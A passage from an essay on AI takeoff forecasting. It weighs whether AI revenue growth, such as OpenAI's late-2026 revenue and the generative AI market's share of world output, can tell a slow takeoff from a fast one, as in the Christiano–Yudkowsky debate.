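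The objection greatly weakens the test. If the fast view always allowed for $100 billion of revenue and its range ran only from there to $10 trillion, reaching $200 billion would rule out just 15% of that range on a log scale. Someone who started at even odds would then give the slow view only about 54%. Christiano reasonably replied that anyone who expects AI to have little effect before a sudden takeoff must think its revenue will stop growing at some level, and should be able to explain why it could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

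The measure is also biased toward the slow view, as Christiano acknowledged. Each year without an explosion counts in favour of it, but nothing can count strongly for the fast view until an explosion begins. If one began today, AI revenue would be roughly a hundredth of what the slow view requires. In 2026 Christiano reportedly changed his mind and came to expect very rapid progress within months, even though the revenue he proposed to watch has moved in favour of a slow takeoff.

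The slow view can come true in its original form only if revenue catches up before the explosion. If the market kept tripling every year from $200 billion, it would reach $20 trillion in late 2030. That would be soon enough if AI takes over research in 2032, as in METR's simpler model, but not if it does so in 2027.

Revenue may not keep tripling. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, and that the resulting burst of growth could fade, as OpenAI's did after its first year of selling ChatGPT. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped. Insiders blamed a disappointing new model and customers who weren't spending more. Two flat months at one company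 are weak evidence about the whole industry, particularly when a close rival is selling well.

Revenue also doesn't measure the progress that matters most to the case for a fast takeoff. A developer could keep its best model for its own research and move chips from serving customers to that research. Its sales might then stagnate just as its progress sped up. Competition can also hold revenue down despite progress, as Yudkowsky pointed out, because it lets customers keep most of the value AI creates.

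Economic output has shown no comparable signal. Full-year figures for 2026 don't exist yet, but You and Bye put the generative AI market at only about a thousandth of the world economy. Even if all the market's growth over the past year were extra output, it would have added around a tenth of a percentage point to world growth, far too little to notice.

If AI's contribution to output started at a thousandth of the economy and tripled every year, it would take about four years to add five percentage points to annual growth, which would be hard to miss. The first one-year doubling of output would begin a little over two years later. So even a smooth takeoff, with no jump and no further friction, would show up clearly in economic statistics only about two years before that doubling began.
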